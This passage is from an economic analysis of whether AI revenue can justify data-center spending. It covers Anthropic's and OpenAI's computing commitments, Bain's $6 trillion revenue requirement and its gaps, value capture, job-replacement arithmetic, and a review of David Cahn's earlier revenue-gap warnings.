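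Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. Sacra puts Anthropic's backlog at $13.8 billion, which is less than three months of revenue. Customers who pay by use provided 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest customers provided about a quarter. Most customers could switch to a competitor or cut back long before Anthropic's commitments end in 2045.

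The cloud companies' backlogs are therefore weaker evidence of demand than they seem. A contract between Anthropic and Google shows that Anthropic expects to have customers for the computing capacity, but those customers haven't agreed to buy anything. Adding Google's backlog to Anthropic's sales forecasts would count the same expectation twice.

Anthropic can probably meet its commitments for the next year. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before its share sale. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed an offering worth $58 billion to $64 billion, but investors provided $81 billion in the final sale two days later.

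Anthropic's computing commitments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, as in the third quarter of 2026, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year, three times its annualized third-quarter revenue. That growth would be modest by Anthropic's recent standards, but the company has to make the payments even if revenue falls short.

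OpenAI is in a weaker position. 虎嗅网 reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI lowered the target for its latest fundraising from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by early November. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, it could cover about three years of losses at the 2027 rate, so it would run out before 2031.

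OpenAI's payments of $10 billion a quarter would be 30% of Azure's revenue if all of the money were for computing. If OpenAI cut its payments, Microsoft could rent the computers to someone else, and during a shortage it might replace the revenue quickly. Finding customers at the same price would be much harder after the new data centers open. OpenAI would also be most likely to miss payments if AI revenue had disappointed, when other developers would probably be cutting back too.

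## Where the revenue could come from by 2031

Bain identifies markets for about half of the $6 trillion in annual revenue that it says AI needs. Existing types of products would earn $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion in 2031. Advertising, autonomous machines, and industrial simulation and robotics would add about $1.5 trillion. The remaining $3 trillion or so would have to come from products that don't exist yet.

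Even in the named markets, revenue depends on how much AI companies can charge for the benefits they provide. This matters most for simulation and robotics, where Bain's figure looks more like customers' savings than AI companies' revenue.

### Products already on sale

Bain expects consumer products to earn $200 billion to $400 billion in 2031 from subscriptions and advertising, according to 金融界. Businesses would pay AI companies another $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, mostly to make employees more productive in software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT operations.

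At $20 a month, a subscriber pays $240 a year, so meeting the consumer forecast through subscriptions alone would take 830 million to 1.7 billion subscribers. If advertising supplied half the revenue, half as many would be enough. The asset manager PIMCO uses the same price to show how far consumers are from supporting the industry alone. Revenue of $1.2 trillion a year, the bottom of Bain's range for consumers and businesses together, would take 4.9 billion paying users, more than half the world's population. Fewer people would be needed if software agents working for businesses did much of the buying.

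Bain's forecast for business spending is demanding. Mayfield's *The $6 Trillion AI Teammate Economy is Here* (2025), a blog post by a venture capital firm, puts worldwide spending on enterprise software at $660 billion. By that estimate, Bain expects businesses to spend about one and a half to two times as much on AI in 2031 as they recently spent on all their software.

Most of that growth would have to come from existing customers. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, which leaves few new ones to sign up. But spending per customer could rise a lot, because these organizations were still at an early stage of using AI agents, and an agent that works all day can use far more computing than an employee who asks a chatbot a few questions.

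The widely quoted revenue gap of $4.2 trillion comes from using the top of both ranges. Using the bottom of both gives a gap of $4.8 trillion. Talking Points Memo uses a middle revenue figure of $1.5 trillion and gets a gap of about $4.5 trillion.

### Bain's four further sources

**Search and advertising** could add $100 billion to $200 billion, or somewhat more, if AI developers put advertisements in their chatbots and AI replaces most ordinary web search. Much of this money already helps pay for data centers through Google's search business, which earns about $250 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If an advertiser moves its budget from Google's ordinary search results to Google's chatbot, AI revenue rises but Google has no more money than before. If the budget goes to OpenAI instead, OpenAI can afford more computing and Google less. Bain's consumer forecast also includes advertising,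 so the two figures could overlap.

**Autonomous vehicles and machines** could add about $400 billion. Bain includes cars, trucks, drones and other industrial equipment that can operate without a person. Owners would save on training and running costs and keep their machines working for more of the day, while operators of robotaxis and self-driving trucks would sell rides and deliveries. But only part of a robotaxi fare would help pay for a data center, because the fare also has to cover the car, its electricity, cleaning and insurance, and the car does much of its computing on board.

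**Simulation and robots**, which Bain calls physical AI, could add about $900 billion. Engineers could test changes to a machine or factory on a detailed computer model, called a *digital twin*, before making them. Robots, including humanoid ones, could work in places less predictable than an assembly line, such as operating theaters. Bain's figure assumes that AI cuts research and manufacturing costs by 10% in industries such as cars, electronics, semiconductors and aerospace. The savings would come from fewer defective products and from new factories reaching full production sooner.

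**New products** would have to supply about $3 trillion, which is what remains after the other sources are counted. Bain's examples include treatments for rare diseases that are currently too expensive to develop, mental health support at any hour, materials for better batteries and chips, and automated research in fields from neuroscience to fusion power. These examples do not add up to $3 trillion. Bain puts the unmet demand for mental health support, for instance, in the billions of dollars.

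The exact remainder depends on which ends of Bain's ranges the subtraction uses:

| Trillions of dollars in 2031 | Low revenue forecasts | High revenue forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Required revenue | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Consumer products | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Business products | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Revenue gap | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Search and advertising | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Autonomous vehicles and machines | −0.4 | −0.4 |
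| Simulation and robots | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Without an identified market | 3.4 | 2.7 |

Between 45% and 57% of the required revenue therefore has no identified market.

Talking Points Memo partly defends this. In 1995, nobody could have listed all the businesses the internet would make possible, so it isn't surprising that nobody can list AI's future products now. This is a good reason not to treat the remainder as zero.

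Time is the harder problem. Bain & Company estimates that the internet shifted $1.4 trillion of profits between businesses over 20 years, and the new AI products have about five years to reach $3 trillion in annual sales. New drugs typically take around a decade to reach patients after discovery, and fusion power plants will probably take longer. If AI makes an important discovery in either field in 2028, most of the revenue will arrive after 2031. New software could sell much sooner, but most of Bain's examples are things companies have to test, manufacture or build first.

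The industry needs these products mainly because Bain's test is strict. The markets Bain can name total $2.6 trillion to $3.3 trillion. Earning a 10% return on the data centers that forecasters expect by about 2030 would take about $2.3 trillion of revenue at a 50% margin, or $3.5 trillion at 33%. The named markets could therefore make the data centers a decent investment if margins are high and the owners receive most of what customers pay. This also assumes that Bain's market sizes measure revenue, which is doubtful for the $900 billion.

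### How much of the benefit sellers keep

*Value capture* is the share of the benefit from a product that its seller receives as revenue. Suppose an AI design tool saves a carmaker $10 million a year. The carmaker won't pay $10 million for it, because it would then be no better off. If it pays $3 million, the seller's value capture is 30%. The carmaker keeps the other $7 million at first, but if its competitors make the same saving, all the carmakers may cut their prices and pass much of the saving on to car buyers.

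In its estimate for simulation and robots, Bain appears to count all of the customers' savings as AI revenue. It values a 10% cut in costs at $900 billion, which implies total costs of $9 trillion. AI companies would receive the full $900 billion only if their customers handed over everything they saved.

Bain's $900 billion is much more likely to be the total saving than the sellers' share of a larger one. If sellers captured 30% of the saving, a $900 billion share would imply a total saving of $3 trillion. If that were 10% of costs, the costs would be $30 trillion, about as much as the entire United States economy produces in a year, yet Bain's figure covers only a few industries.

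The table shows how much revenue a $900 billion saving would produce, and what that does to the part of the $6 trillion that has no identified market:

| Value capture | Revenue from simulation and robots | Revenue without an identified market |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $900 billion | $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion |
| 50% | $450 billion | $3.2 trillion to $3.9 trillion |
| 30% | $270 billion | $3.3 trillion to $4.0 trillion |
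| 10% | $90 billion | $3.5 trillion to $4.2 trillion |

At 30%, the markets Bain names would together bring in $2.0 trillion to $2.7 trillion, which might no longer be enough for a 10% return even at a 50% margin.

The share that sellers can keep depends mostly on competition. If AI can use $5 of computing to do a task that costs an employer $100 in wages, a company with the only suitable model might charge $80. If ten companies have suitable models, they will undercut each other until the price is much closer to $5, so the employer saves more and the AI industry earns less for the same work.

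In *The AI Economics Don't Add Up*, the economist Baker (2026) argues that this will happen across most of the market. He thinks the great majority of users don't need the most advanced models and can use cheap Chinese ones, or the basic models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell for 50 cents per million tokens of output. A million tokens is enough for about 75 twenty-page papers. Baker thinks the industry needs at least $1 trillion a year in revenue to break even. At 50 cents per million tokens, AI companies would have to sell the equivalent of 150 trillion papers a year to earn that much.

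The number of papers is a poor guide to demand, because AI agents write a lot of code and intermediate work that no person reads. Many customers also pay more for better models. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year when cheap alternatives were available. But Baker is right that a cheap model limits what anyone can charge for a task it does well. As cheap models improve, that limit applies to more tasks, so the leading companies have to keep finding harder work that customers will pay extra for.

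Consumers already get large benefits from generative AI but pay little for them. Stanford HAI estimates that Americans' *consumer surplus* from it, the value they get beyond what they pay, reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. That is about $1,500 for each of 115 million users. Most of the tools they use are free or nearly free. If every user paid $20 a month, sellers would collect about $28 billion a year, or 16% of the surplus. Sellers clearly have room to charge more, but people who value a chatbot at $1,500 a year won't pay close to that if a similar one is free.

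Bain & Company's profit estimate suggests that its forecast of AI revenue from businesses assumes AI companies capture a fairly large share of the gains. Bain expects companies to keep about $1.1 trillion of new profits by 2035 from using AI to do existing work more cheaply, on top of what consumers gain from lower prices and better products. If that is a yearly amount and the figure for 2031 is similar, AI companies' $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion in revenue would be about half of what they and their customers gain together. If the $1.1 trillion is a total for the whole decade, the AI companies' share would be higher.

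### The calculation behind 250 million jobs

In mid-October, two weeks after Bain's chapter appeared, several headlines claimed that AI would have to replace 250 million jobs to pay for its data centers. The figure seems to come from Ivezic (2026), *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M*, an article published three days before the chapter. Ivezic's calculation starts with a requirement of $2.5 trillion a year, so it doesn't depend on Bain's $6 trillion.

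The $2.5 trillion is close to other analysts' estimates. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) discuss independent estimates that Callum Williams of *The Economist* compared. These range from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of additional AI revenue a year by 2030.

If a job pays $100,000 a year and an AI company receives that full amount for doing it, $2.5 trillion of revenue would take 25 million jobs. But if AI companies keep only 10% of the value, they receive $10,000 per job and need 250 million. Ivezic's summary gives both numbers and explains that the result depends on the share AI companies keep. The same calculation works for any share, and for Bain's requirement:

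| Value capture | Revenue per $100,000 job | Jobs for $2.5 trillion | Jobs for $6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | 25 million | 60 million |
| 50% | $50,000 | 50 million | 120 million |
| 25% | $25,000 | 100 million | 240 million |
| 10% | $10,000 | 250 million | 600 million |

Later coverage left out the smaller number. The headline of *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (Collins, 2026), published by TechRadar, presents replacing 250 million jobs as the only solution. A day later, *AI Revenue Target Equals 250 Million Jobs* (Blake, 2026) equated $2.5 trillion with 250 million jobs paying $100,000 each. This omits the 10% share and is wrong by a factor of ten, because those jobs would pay $25 trillion. Mayfield estimates that all the world's white-collar workers together are paid only $30 trillion.

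The comparison with 159 million American payroll jobs also makes the requirement look harder to meet than it is. AI companies sell worldwide, and some of their revenue will come from advertising or new products that don't replace anyone's work. AI can also do a quarter of the work in four jobs without eliminating any of them. But most of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000. If the average job paid $50,000, every job count in the table would double.

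The calculation is useful mainly as a measure of scale. Meeting the same revenue target could require a modest or an enormous change in the world's labor market, depending on a share that nobody can yet estimate well.

### Wages as a market for AI

Some optimistic investors argue that forecasts based on technology budgets are too low, because AI that can do whole jobs competes for the money companies spend on wages. Mayfield compares the $30 trillion of white-collar pay with $660 billion of enterprise software spending and concludes that AI "teammates" could be a $6 trillion opportunity, equal to a fifth of white-collar pay. This matches Bain's figure for what the industry needs only by coincidence. Mayfield also expects AI to create jobs on balance, by helping businesses expand.

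The World Economic Forum (2026) published a similar argument in January, based on an analysis of 18,000 tasks in O*NET, a database of American occupations. It valued the work that AI could do or assist with at $4.5 trillion a year in the United States, and concluded that the returns on AI investment were "within reach".

This pool of work is large enough in principle. The United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so the same proportion worldwide would be worth about $18 trillion. AI companies could earn $6 trillion from it if they captured one-third of its value, or $2.3 trillion if they captured about one-eighth. Both calculations assume that employers everywhere will use AI for all of this work by 2031. They also include tasks in which AI only helps an employee. The employer still has to pay that employee, so it saves much less than the full wage.

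Bain's forecast range for revenue from businesses is well above what they spend on software, so it must already include some of the money that now goes to employees. The introduction to Bain's technology report also describes operating budgets moving from headcount to tokens. An optimist can reasonably think Bain's range is too low, but adding the wage pool to it would count some revenue twice.

The effect on workers could be large. PIMCO estimates that if AI companies earned $1.2 trillion a year entirely from savings on American labor, workers' share of national income would fall by about four percentage points. It fell by about five during the "China shock", when competition from Chinese imports eliminated many manufacturing jobs. If the savings came from workers worldwide, $1.2 trillion would be only about 1% of world income, but Bain's $6 trillion would be over 4%. If AI companies captured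 only part of the savings, wages would have to fall further, unless workers found other jobs.

#### Can AI do the work?

AI's ability to do paid work has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as design and data work, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

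A higher success rate can increase what customers will pay by much more than it increases the amount of finished work. Suppose a freelancer charges $100 for a project. The customer tries AI first, spends $20 of an employee's time checking the result, and hires the freelancer if it isn't good enough. The most the customer would pay for the AI attempt is the expected saving minus the cost of checking:

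| Success rate | Expected saving | Cost of checking | Most the customer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $2.50 | $20 | Nothing |
| 21% | $21 | $20 | $1 |
| 41% | $41 | $20 | $21 |
| 80% | $80 | $20 | $60 |

In this example, raising the success rate from 21% to 41% makes the AI about 20 times as valuable. The $20 is invented, and checking costs much less for some tasks than others, but the example helps explain how revenue could jump once AI becomes reliable enough. Competition could still push the price well below the most that customers would pay.

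Freelance projects are also easier to hand over to AI than most jobs, because they come with written instructions and end with something the customer can inspect. An employee often has to work out what needs doing, persuade other people to help and take responsibility when something goes wrong. The index is therefore better evidence that AI can take over pieces of work than that it can replace whole employees. But AI has improved so fast that its current limits may no longer apply in 2031.

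#### Is it making companies more productive?

The economic evidence is much weaker. In November, the economist Jason Furman described the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). If AI were already replacing labor on the scale optimists expect, output per worker should be rising noticeably faster.

But AI revenue is still too small for this to be strong evidence either way. Customers pay at most about $270 billion a year for AI, or roughly 0.2% of world output. Even if AI were worth three times what they paid, the benefit would be about 0.7% of output, spread over several years. Statisticians would have trouble separating that from everything else that affects productivity. Weak productivity gains now are therefore compatible with AI revenue of $1.8 trillion in 2031, or far less.

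AI revenue in 2031 will probably depend less on what AI can do than on how quickly employers reorganize their work and how much they have to pay for AI. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, Bernstein and Cummings (2026) call the revenue needed to close the gap between AI spending and revenue "implausibly large", and for them the question is when AI companies will start making money. Someone who expects AI to do most office work eventually could agree with them about the next five years.

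### One extra percentage point of growth

A simple calculation roughly supports Crawford's claim that funding the buildout would take about one extra percentage point of world growth each year. The world economy produces a little over $120 trillion a year. If it grew by 3% a year from $120 trillion, it would reach $139 trillion after five years, before inflation. At 4%, it would reach $146 trillion. The difference is about $7 trillion, close to Bain's $6 trillion.

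The claim therefore works if each dollar of AI revenue adds about a dollar to world output. It generally adds less, because revenue is everything a company receives from its customers, while gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value each company adds, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (Jassem, 2026) compares the revenue AI needs with the GDP of individual countries and finds that only the United States and China have larger economies. The comparison conveys how big $6 trillion is, but the companies in any large country have combined revenue well above its GDP because they sell so much to each other.

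AI revenue can rise without any GDP growth. Suppose an accounting firm charges its clients $300 and buys nothing from other companies, so it adds $300 to GDP. It then pays $100 for AI and cuts its wage bill by $150, while its clients pay the same as before. The firm now adds $200 and the AI company adds up to $100, so together they add no more than $300. AI revenue has risen by $100, but GDP will grow only if the accountants who lost their jobs produce something elsewhere.

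AI can also add much more to GDP than AI companies receive in revenue. If a drug company pays $100 for AI and discovers a medicine that it sells for $1,000, GDP could rise by as much as $1,000, ten times what the AI company received.

The next table shows how much growth $6 trillion of AI revenue would require if all of it came from new output, starting with the same $120 trillion economy and 3% growth without AI:

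| Share of new output that AI companies receive | New output needed by 2031 | World growth needed | Extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6 trillion | 3.9% a year | 0.9 points |
| 50% | $12 trillion | 4.7% a year | 1.7 points |
| 25% | $24 trillion | 6.3% a year | 3.3 points |

If half the revenue came from money that customers already spend on wages or search advertising, the new output needed would fall by half. Crawford's one percentage point could then be about right if, for example, AI companies received half the value of that new output.

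That combination doesn't fit Bain's advice very well. Bain wants most of the additional revenue to come from new products instead of savings on existing work. But new drugs, batteries and power plants would mostly earn money for the companies that make them, and AI companies would receive a small part. If their share were 25%, the $3 trillion that Bain assigns to new products would require $12 trillion of new output. World growth would have to rise by 1.7 percentage points a year for that alone.

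Faster GDP growth in the next few years also wouldn't prove that AI was paying for itself, because construction counts toward GDP when it happens, whether or not the buildings ever make money. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American buildout to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Imported chips reduce the effect on GDP, but some of the growth during a building boom is the same spending that future revenue has to justify.

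## What became of earlier warnings

Analysts have warned since 2023 that AI brings in far less revenue than its data centers require. By December 2026, the downturn that some of them expected had not arrived. Spending had risen much faster than they forecast. AI revenue had grown by an even larger percentage, but the dollar gap between required and actual revenue was many times wider.

### Cahn's $200 billion and $600 billion

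The longest-running series of estimates began in September 2023 with Cahn's *AI's $200B Question*, published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Cahn expected Nvidia to be selling AI chips at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2023. He estimated that running the chips in data centers would cost about as much as buying them, for a total of $100 billion. The businesses using the chips would want a 50% margin, so he doubled that total to get the $200 billion they would need from customers.

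Cahn compared this with a deliberately generous guess at AI revenue. He assumed that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple would each earn $10 billion a year from AI and that six other companies would each earn $5 billion, then added the $1 billion that OpenAI was reportedly earning. The total was $71 billion, which left a gap of more than $125 billion.

By June 2024, when Cahn published Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*, Nvidia's expected sales had tripled to about $150 billion a year. By the same calculation, the required revenue was now $600 billion, and the shortfall had grown to $500 billion.

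Both requirements are for the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over the chips' useful life. Tom's Hardware's *AI industry needs to earn $600 billion per year* turned the second one into a yearly requirement, which would be correct only if companies spent the same amount every year. If chips last five years, each year's purchases must bring in $120 billion a year, and five years' worth of purchases running at once must bring in $600 billion a year. When spending is growing quickly, the older purchases are smaller, so the industry needs less than $600 billion a year. Cahn's own calculation has the same problem, because it subtracts one year's revenue from a lifetime requirement.

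Cahn has kept multiplying chip spending by four, but his reasons have changed. In 2023, he added a dollar for energy to each dollar spent on chips and left out any profit for cloud providers. In the latest version, *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026), the added dollar covers the rest of the data center's capital cost, and a single 50% margin covers both the cloud provider and the company selling the AI product.

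The multiplier may now be too low. Lee and Greenbaum's assumptions imply that Nvidia receives about 42% of the cost of an AI data center, so estimating the cost of the whole site would mean multiplying Nvidia's sales by about 2.4. Cahn also expects the formula to underestimate spending even more as memory prices rise and companies buy more AI chips from other suppliers.

### Spending and revenue since 2023

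The table compares Cahn's four estimates with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Buteau's *Lessons from David Cahn*, the June 2025 estimate assumed that Nvidia's sales would reach about $210 billion a year by the end of 2025. Viola's *The 2 Trillion Dollars Problem* reports, based on a company update, that OpenAI's run-rate at that point was over $20 billion.

| Cahn's estimate | Nvidia sales it assumes, per year | Required lifetime revenue | OpenAI and Anthropic, yearly revenue |
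|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion | About $1 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion | About $4 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion | About $28 billion (end of 2025) |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1.5 trillion | $108 billion (third quarter) |

The requirement grew to 7.5 times its original size in less than three years, while the two developers' revenue grew about a hundredfold. Their revenue equaled 0.5% of the requirement in 2023 and 7% in 2026, but the gap between the two still grew from $199 billion to about $1.4 trillion.

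Cahn's newest figure was out of date within four months. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. Under Cahn's formula, the required AI revenue is now $1.7 trillion. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) adds that Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter. If data centers again account for 93% of Nvidia's revenue, the requirement rises to $1.9 trillion.

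Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the spending. In July 2024, Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs expected the AI buildout to cost over $1 trillion "in the next several years" and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve (quoted in Willison, 2024). The five hyperscalers alone are on course to make about $1.2 trillion of capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026, though some of it is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found that their spending had grown by 70% a year and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. Company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth, but Bain's estimate for the year is $780 billion.

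Cahn's 2023 list of companies that might earn money from AI included Apple, Tesla and X but not Anthropic, which was earning more than OpenAI by the third quarter of 2026. Cahn now writes that AI coding has made it clearer how data centers could earn back their cost. Bain's forecast for 2031 could also be missing large sources of revenue.

### The glut that hasn't come

Cahn made other predictions that are easier to check than the revenue gap. In his 2023 article, he argued that companies were building too much computing capacity and that a shortage would give way to a glut. In his 2024 article, he reported that the shortage had largely ended, and predicted that Nvidia's next chip, the B100, would bring another shortage and a "final surge in demand" for the company's chips.

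Nvidia's sales kept growing and have nearly tripled from the level that the 2024 article assumed. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That autumn, Anthropic was still paying extra for computing at short notice. Anyone who had stopped building in 2024 because they expected a glut would have missed at least two years of strong demand.

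Cahn also argued that data-center owners would have little power over prices and that better chips would quickly make Nvidia's H100 less valuable. The price of tokens has fallen steeply, but rents for old chips have held up well so far. Cahn was predicting the H100's value three or four years after purchase, so his prediction can't be properly tested on chips bought in mid-2024 until 2027 and 2028.

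The record for 2026 is mixed. In *AI in 2026*, Cahn predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centers and faster adoption by users. Adoption sped up and many sites are late, but in July Cahn reported that spending growth had picked up again instead of slowing.

Cahn calls the arithmetic "consistent and predictive". It is consistent, since doubling the hyperscalers' expected $750 billion of data-center spending gives the same $1.5 trillion as quadrupling Nvidia's sales, but this is weak confirmation because much of that $750 billion is spent on Nvidia's chips. The formula can't predict a downturn, or even revenue, because spending is its only changing input.

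### A fairer test of Cahn's numbers

By the third quarter of 2026, customers were paying about $200 billion a year for AI, which in one sense answers the $200 billion question. But that money also paid for the use of chips that companies bought in 2024 and 2025, which cost far more than those bought in 2023.

Spreading each requirement over the life of the chips makes a better comparison. If each year's purchases start earning money the following year and bring in equal amounts for five years, the purchases behind the first three estimates would need to bring in $40 billion, $120 billion and $168 billion a year. All three sets of purchases would be earning money by 2026, so the industry would need $328 billion in revenue that year.

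In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue 2025*, Dubach estimates actual 2025 revenue at roughly $100 billion to $135 billion by adding up the run-rates that AI sellers have disclosed. The 2026 range is the rate at which customers were paying in the third quarter.

| Year | Revenue needed | Actual revenue | Share of the requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $160 billion | $100 billion to $135 billion | 63% to 84% |
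| 2026 | $328 billion | $170 billion to $270 billion | 52% to 82% |
| 2027 | $628 billion | | |

On this test, AI revenue has fallen short in both years, but by much less than the headline gaps suggest. If the chips last six years, the requirement for 2026 drops to $273 billion, which is almost equal to the top of the revenue range. Cahn's figures also use the sales rate expected at the end of each year, which is higher than the year's actual purchases, so the true requirements are probably somewhat lower.

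The 2027 requirement looks harder to meet, because revenue would have to average 2.3 to 3.7 times its rate in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's run-rate is flat and Anthropic's growth is slowing, so AI revenue will probably fall further behind.

Cahn's test is much easier to meet than Bain's. It requires $750 billion of yearly spending to bring in $1.5 trillion of revenue over the life of the equipment, or $300 billion a year for five years. This is close to the $290 billion a year that would give investors a 10% return at a 50% margin. Bain's 25% ratio would require $3 trillion of revenue in the same year as the spending.

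### Bain's 2025 estimate

Bain's first version of the calculation, from September 2025, required $2 trillion of revenue to support $500 billion of yearly spending by 2030. Bain then looked for money that could supply it. The chart in Crawford, Hoecker and Aulanier's *Technology Report 2025* (2025) has three sources:

- About $430 billion from companies moving all the computing they do on their own premises to the cloud.
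- About $510 billion from using AI to cut the cost of sales, marketing and customer support by 20%.
- About $270 billion from using AI to cut the cost of research and development by 20%.

These add up to about $1.2 trillion, which left the gap of $800 billion.

The $1.2 trillion was the amount available if companies spent all of those savings on computing, which would give AI's suppliers all the value. It wasn't a forecast of AI revenue. Bain's wording is also confusing, because the chapter describes companies putting the savings "into capital spending on new data centers", but $780 billion of savings would more than cover $500 billion of construction. The calculation works only if the savings count as revenue for the companies that own the data centers.

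| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Target year | 2030 | 2031 |
| Yearly spending | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Required revenue | $2 trillion | $6 trillion |
| Revenue or funds that Bain expected | $1.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion |
| Gap | $0.8 trillion | $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion |

Required revenue tripled because projected spending tripled. If spending had stayed at $500 billion, Bain's 2026 revenue forecast would have left a gap of $200 billion to $800 billion, no larger than the year before, so the higher spending forecast accounts for essentially all of the gap's increase.

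The row for expected money compares a hypothetical pool of savings with a revenue forecast. The two figures are close, but they can't show whether Bain's expectations of what customers will pay rose or fell in a year when Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold.

Bain's 2025 spending forecast proved too low almost immediately. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2025, including new finance leases, was nearly half a trillion dollars, about what Bain expected the world to spend on new data centers in 2030. Bain's revenue warning is also about 2030, so it can't be checked for another four years. The 2025 chapter warned that without new innovations progress could slow, leaving the field to companies in countries with enough public funding, but it didn't predict a crash.

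### Why the gap can widen while revenue grows

Bain's calculation requires $4 of revenue for each $1 of spending, so the gap narrows only if AI revenue rises by more than $4 for every $1 increase in spending.

Suppose the industry spends $400 billion on data centers and earns $100 billion. If it needs revenue of four times its spending, or $1.6 trillion, the gap is $1.5 trillion. A year later, revenue has doubled to $200 billion and spending has risen by half, to $600 billion. The industry now needs $2.4 trillion, and the gap has grown to $2.2 trillion even though revenue grew twice as fast as spending.

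In the third year, the companies lose confidence and cut spending back to $400 billion, while revenue stays at $200 billion. The gap shrinks to $1.4 trillion, its lowest level so far, in the year the boom ends. The gap can therefore widen during excellent sales growth and narrow during a downturn.

The size of the gap also doesn't show when a downturn will come, because companies don't decide what to build based on the whole industry's revenue. S&P Global (2026) argues that an investment cycle turns when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. During a shortage, one more data center can look profitable even if the industry is building too many.

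Companies with enough cash can keep spending for some time despite a large gap between AI spending and AI revenue. In 2021, the companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms held 3.3 times as much cash as they spent on capital projects, about three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom. S&P Global says this cash reserve has been shrinking since, partly because companies are paying for data centers. The years since 2023 show that rich companies can sustain such a gap for at least three years, but they are weaker evidence about a period when those companies have to borrow.

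### What would count for or against the warnings

Good years alone can't disprove a warning that gives no date, so it needs a test it could fail. The best test is probably the price of computing. In the earlier example of a 200-megawatt campus, the owner had to rent out each chip around the clock for $4.31 an hour to earn 10% at a 50% margin. If rents for that generation of chips settle well below this after the sites now under construction open, the warnings will look right. If rents stay above it for several years with most of the chips in use, the critics will have been wrong about the returns.

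Old chips can also test the claim that owners are overestimating how long their equipment lasts. An H100 bought in 2024 that still earns good money in 2029 would be evidence against it, while early retirements and large write-downs would be evidence for it.

Bain's revenue forecast can be checked well before 2031. Steady growth from the third quarter of 2026 to Bain's expected range would put AI revenue at about $370 billion to $580 billion a year by autumn 2028, and steady growth to $6 trillion would put it at $710 billion to $930 billion. Growth usually slows as an industry gets larger, so revenue on either path should be higher than these figures by then. Any comparison first needs a fixed definition of AI revenue, because Dubach found totals for 2025 ranging from $37 billion to nearly $1.5 trillion.

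Nvidia's profits are much less informative. The $65.3 billion it earned in its latest quarter shows that its customers are spending heavily, but Nvidia would report the same profit whether those customers were about to earn a good return or lose most of their money.

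## What happens if the revenue does not arrive

Bain forecasts a revenue gap of $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion for 2031, but whatever companies actually spend on data centers by the end of that year will have to come from customers, older businesses, lenders or shareholders. The gap could close if AI revenue grows faster than Bain expects, companies build less or computing gets cheaper, or investors could absorb it by accepting lower returns and losses.

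A combination of changes could close the gap. If companies spent $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2031 instead of $1.5 trillion, and that spending equaled 40% of AI revenue, close to the hyperscalers' ratio in 2026, AI would need to bring in $2.5 trillion. That is 39% more than the top of Bain's expected range.

### What each would look like in company accounts

If revenue grows fast enough, the hyperscalers will bring in more cash from operations than they spend on construction, even while they keep building. But 鲍 cites S&P Global's forecast that six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, will have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and won't recover until 2029. 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) puts the low point at minus $200 billion in 2027. The forecast recovery depends on slower capital expenditure as well as higher earnings.

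A spending cut improves free cash flow immediately but barely changes profit, because depreciation on the existing equipment continues. If the owner of the 100-megawatt data center in the earlier example cancels its second site, its free cash flow that year is plus $1 billion instead of minus $3 billion, but its profit is still $0.2 billion, and chip makers and builders lose the sales. Better cash flow at a hyperscaler is therefore weak evidence that AI is paying off. Microsoft's cash flow was strong in the third quarter of 2026 partly because other companies delivered data-center capacity late, which reduced its investment from a planned $50 billion to about $45 billion.

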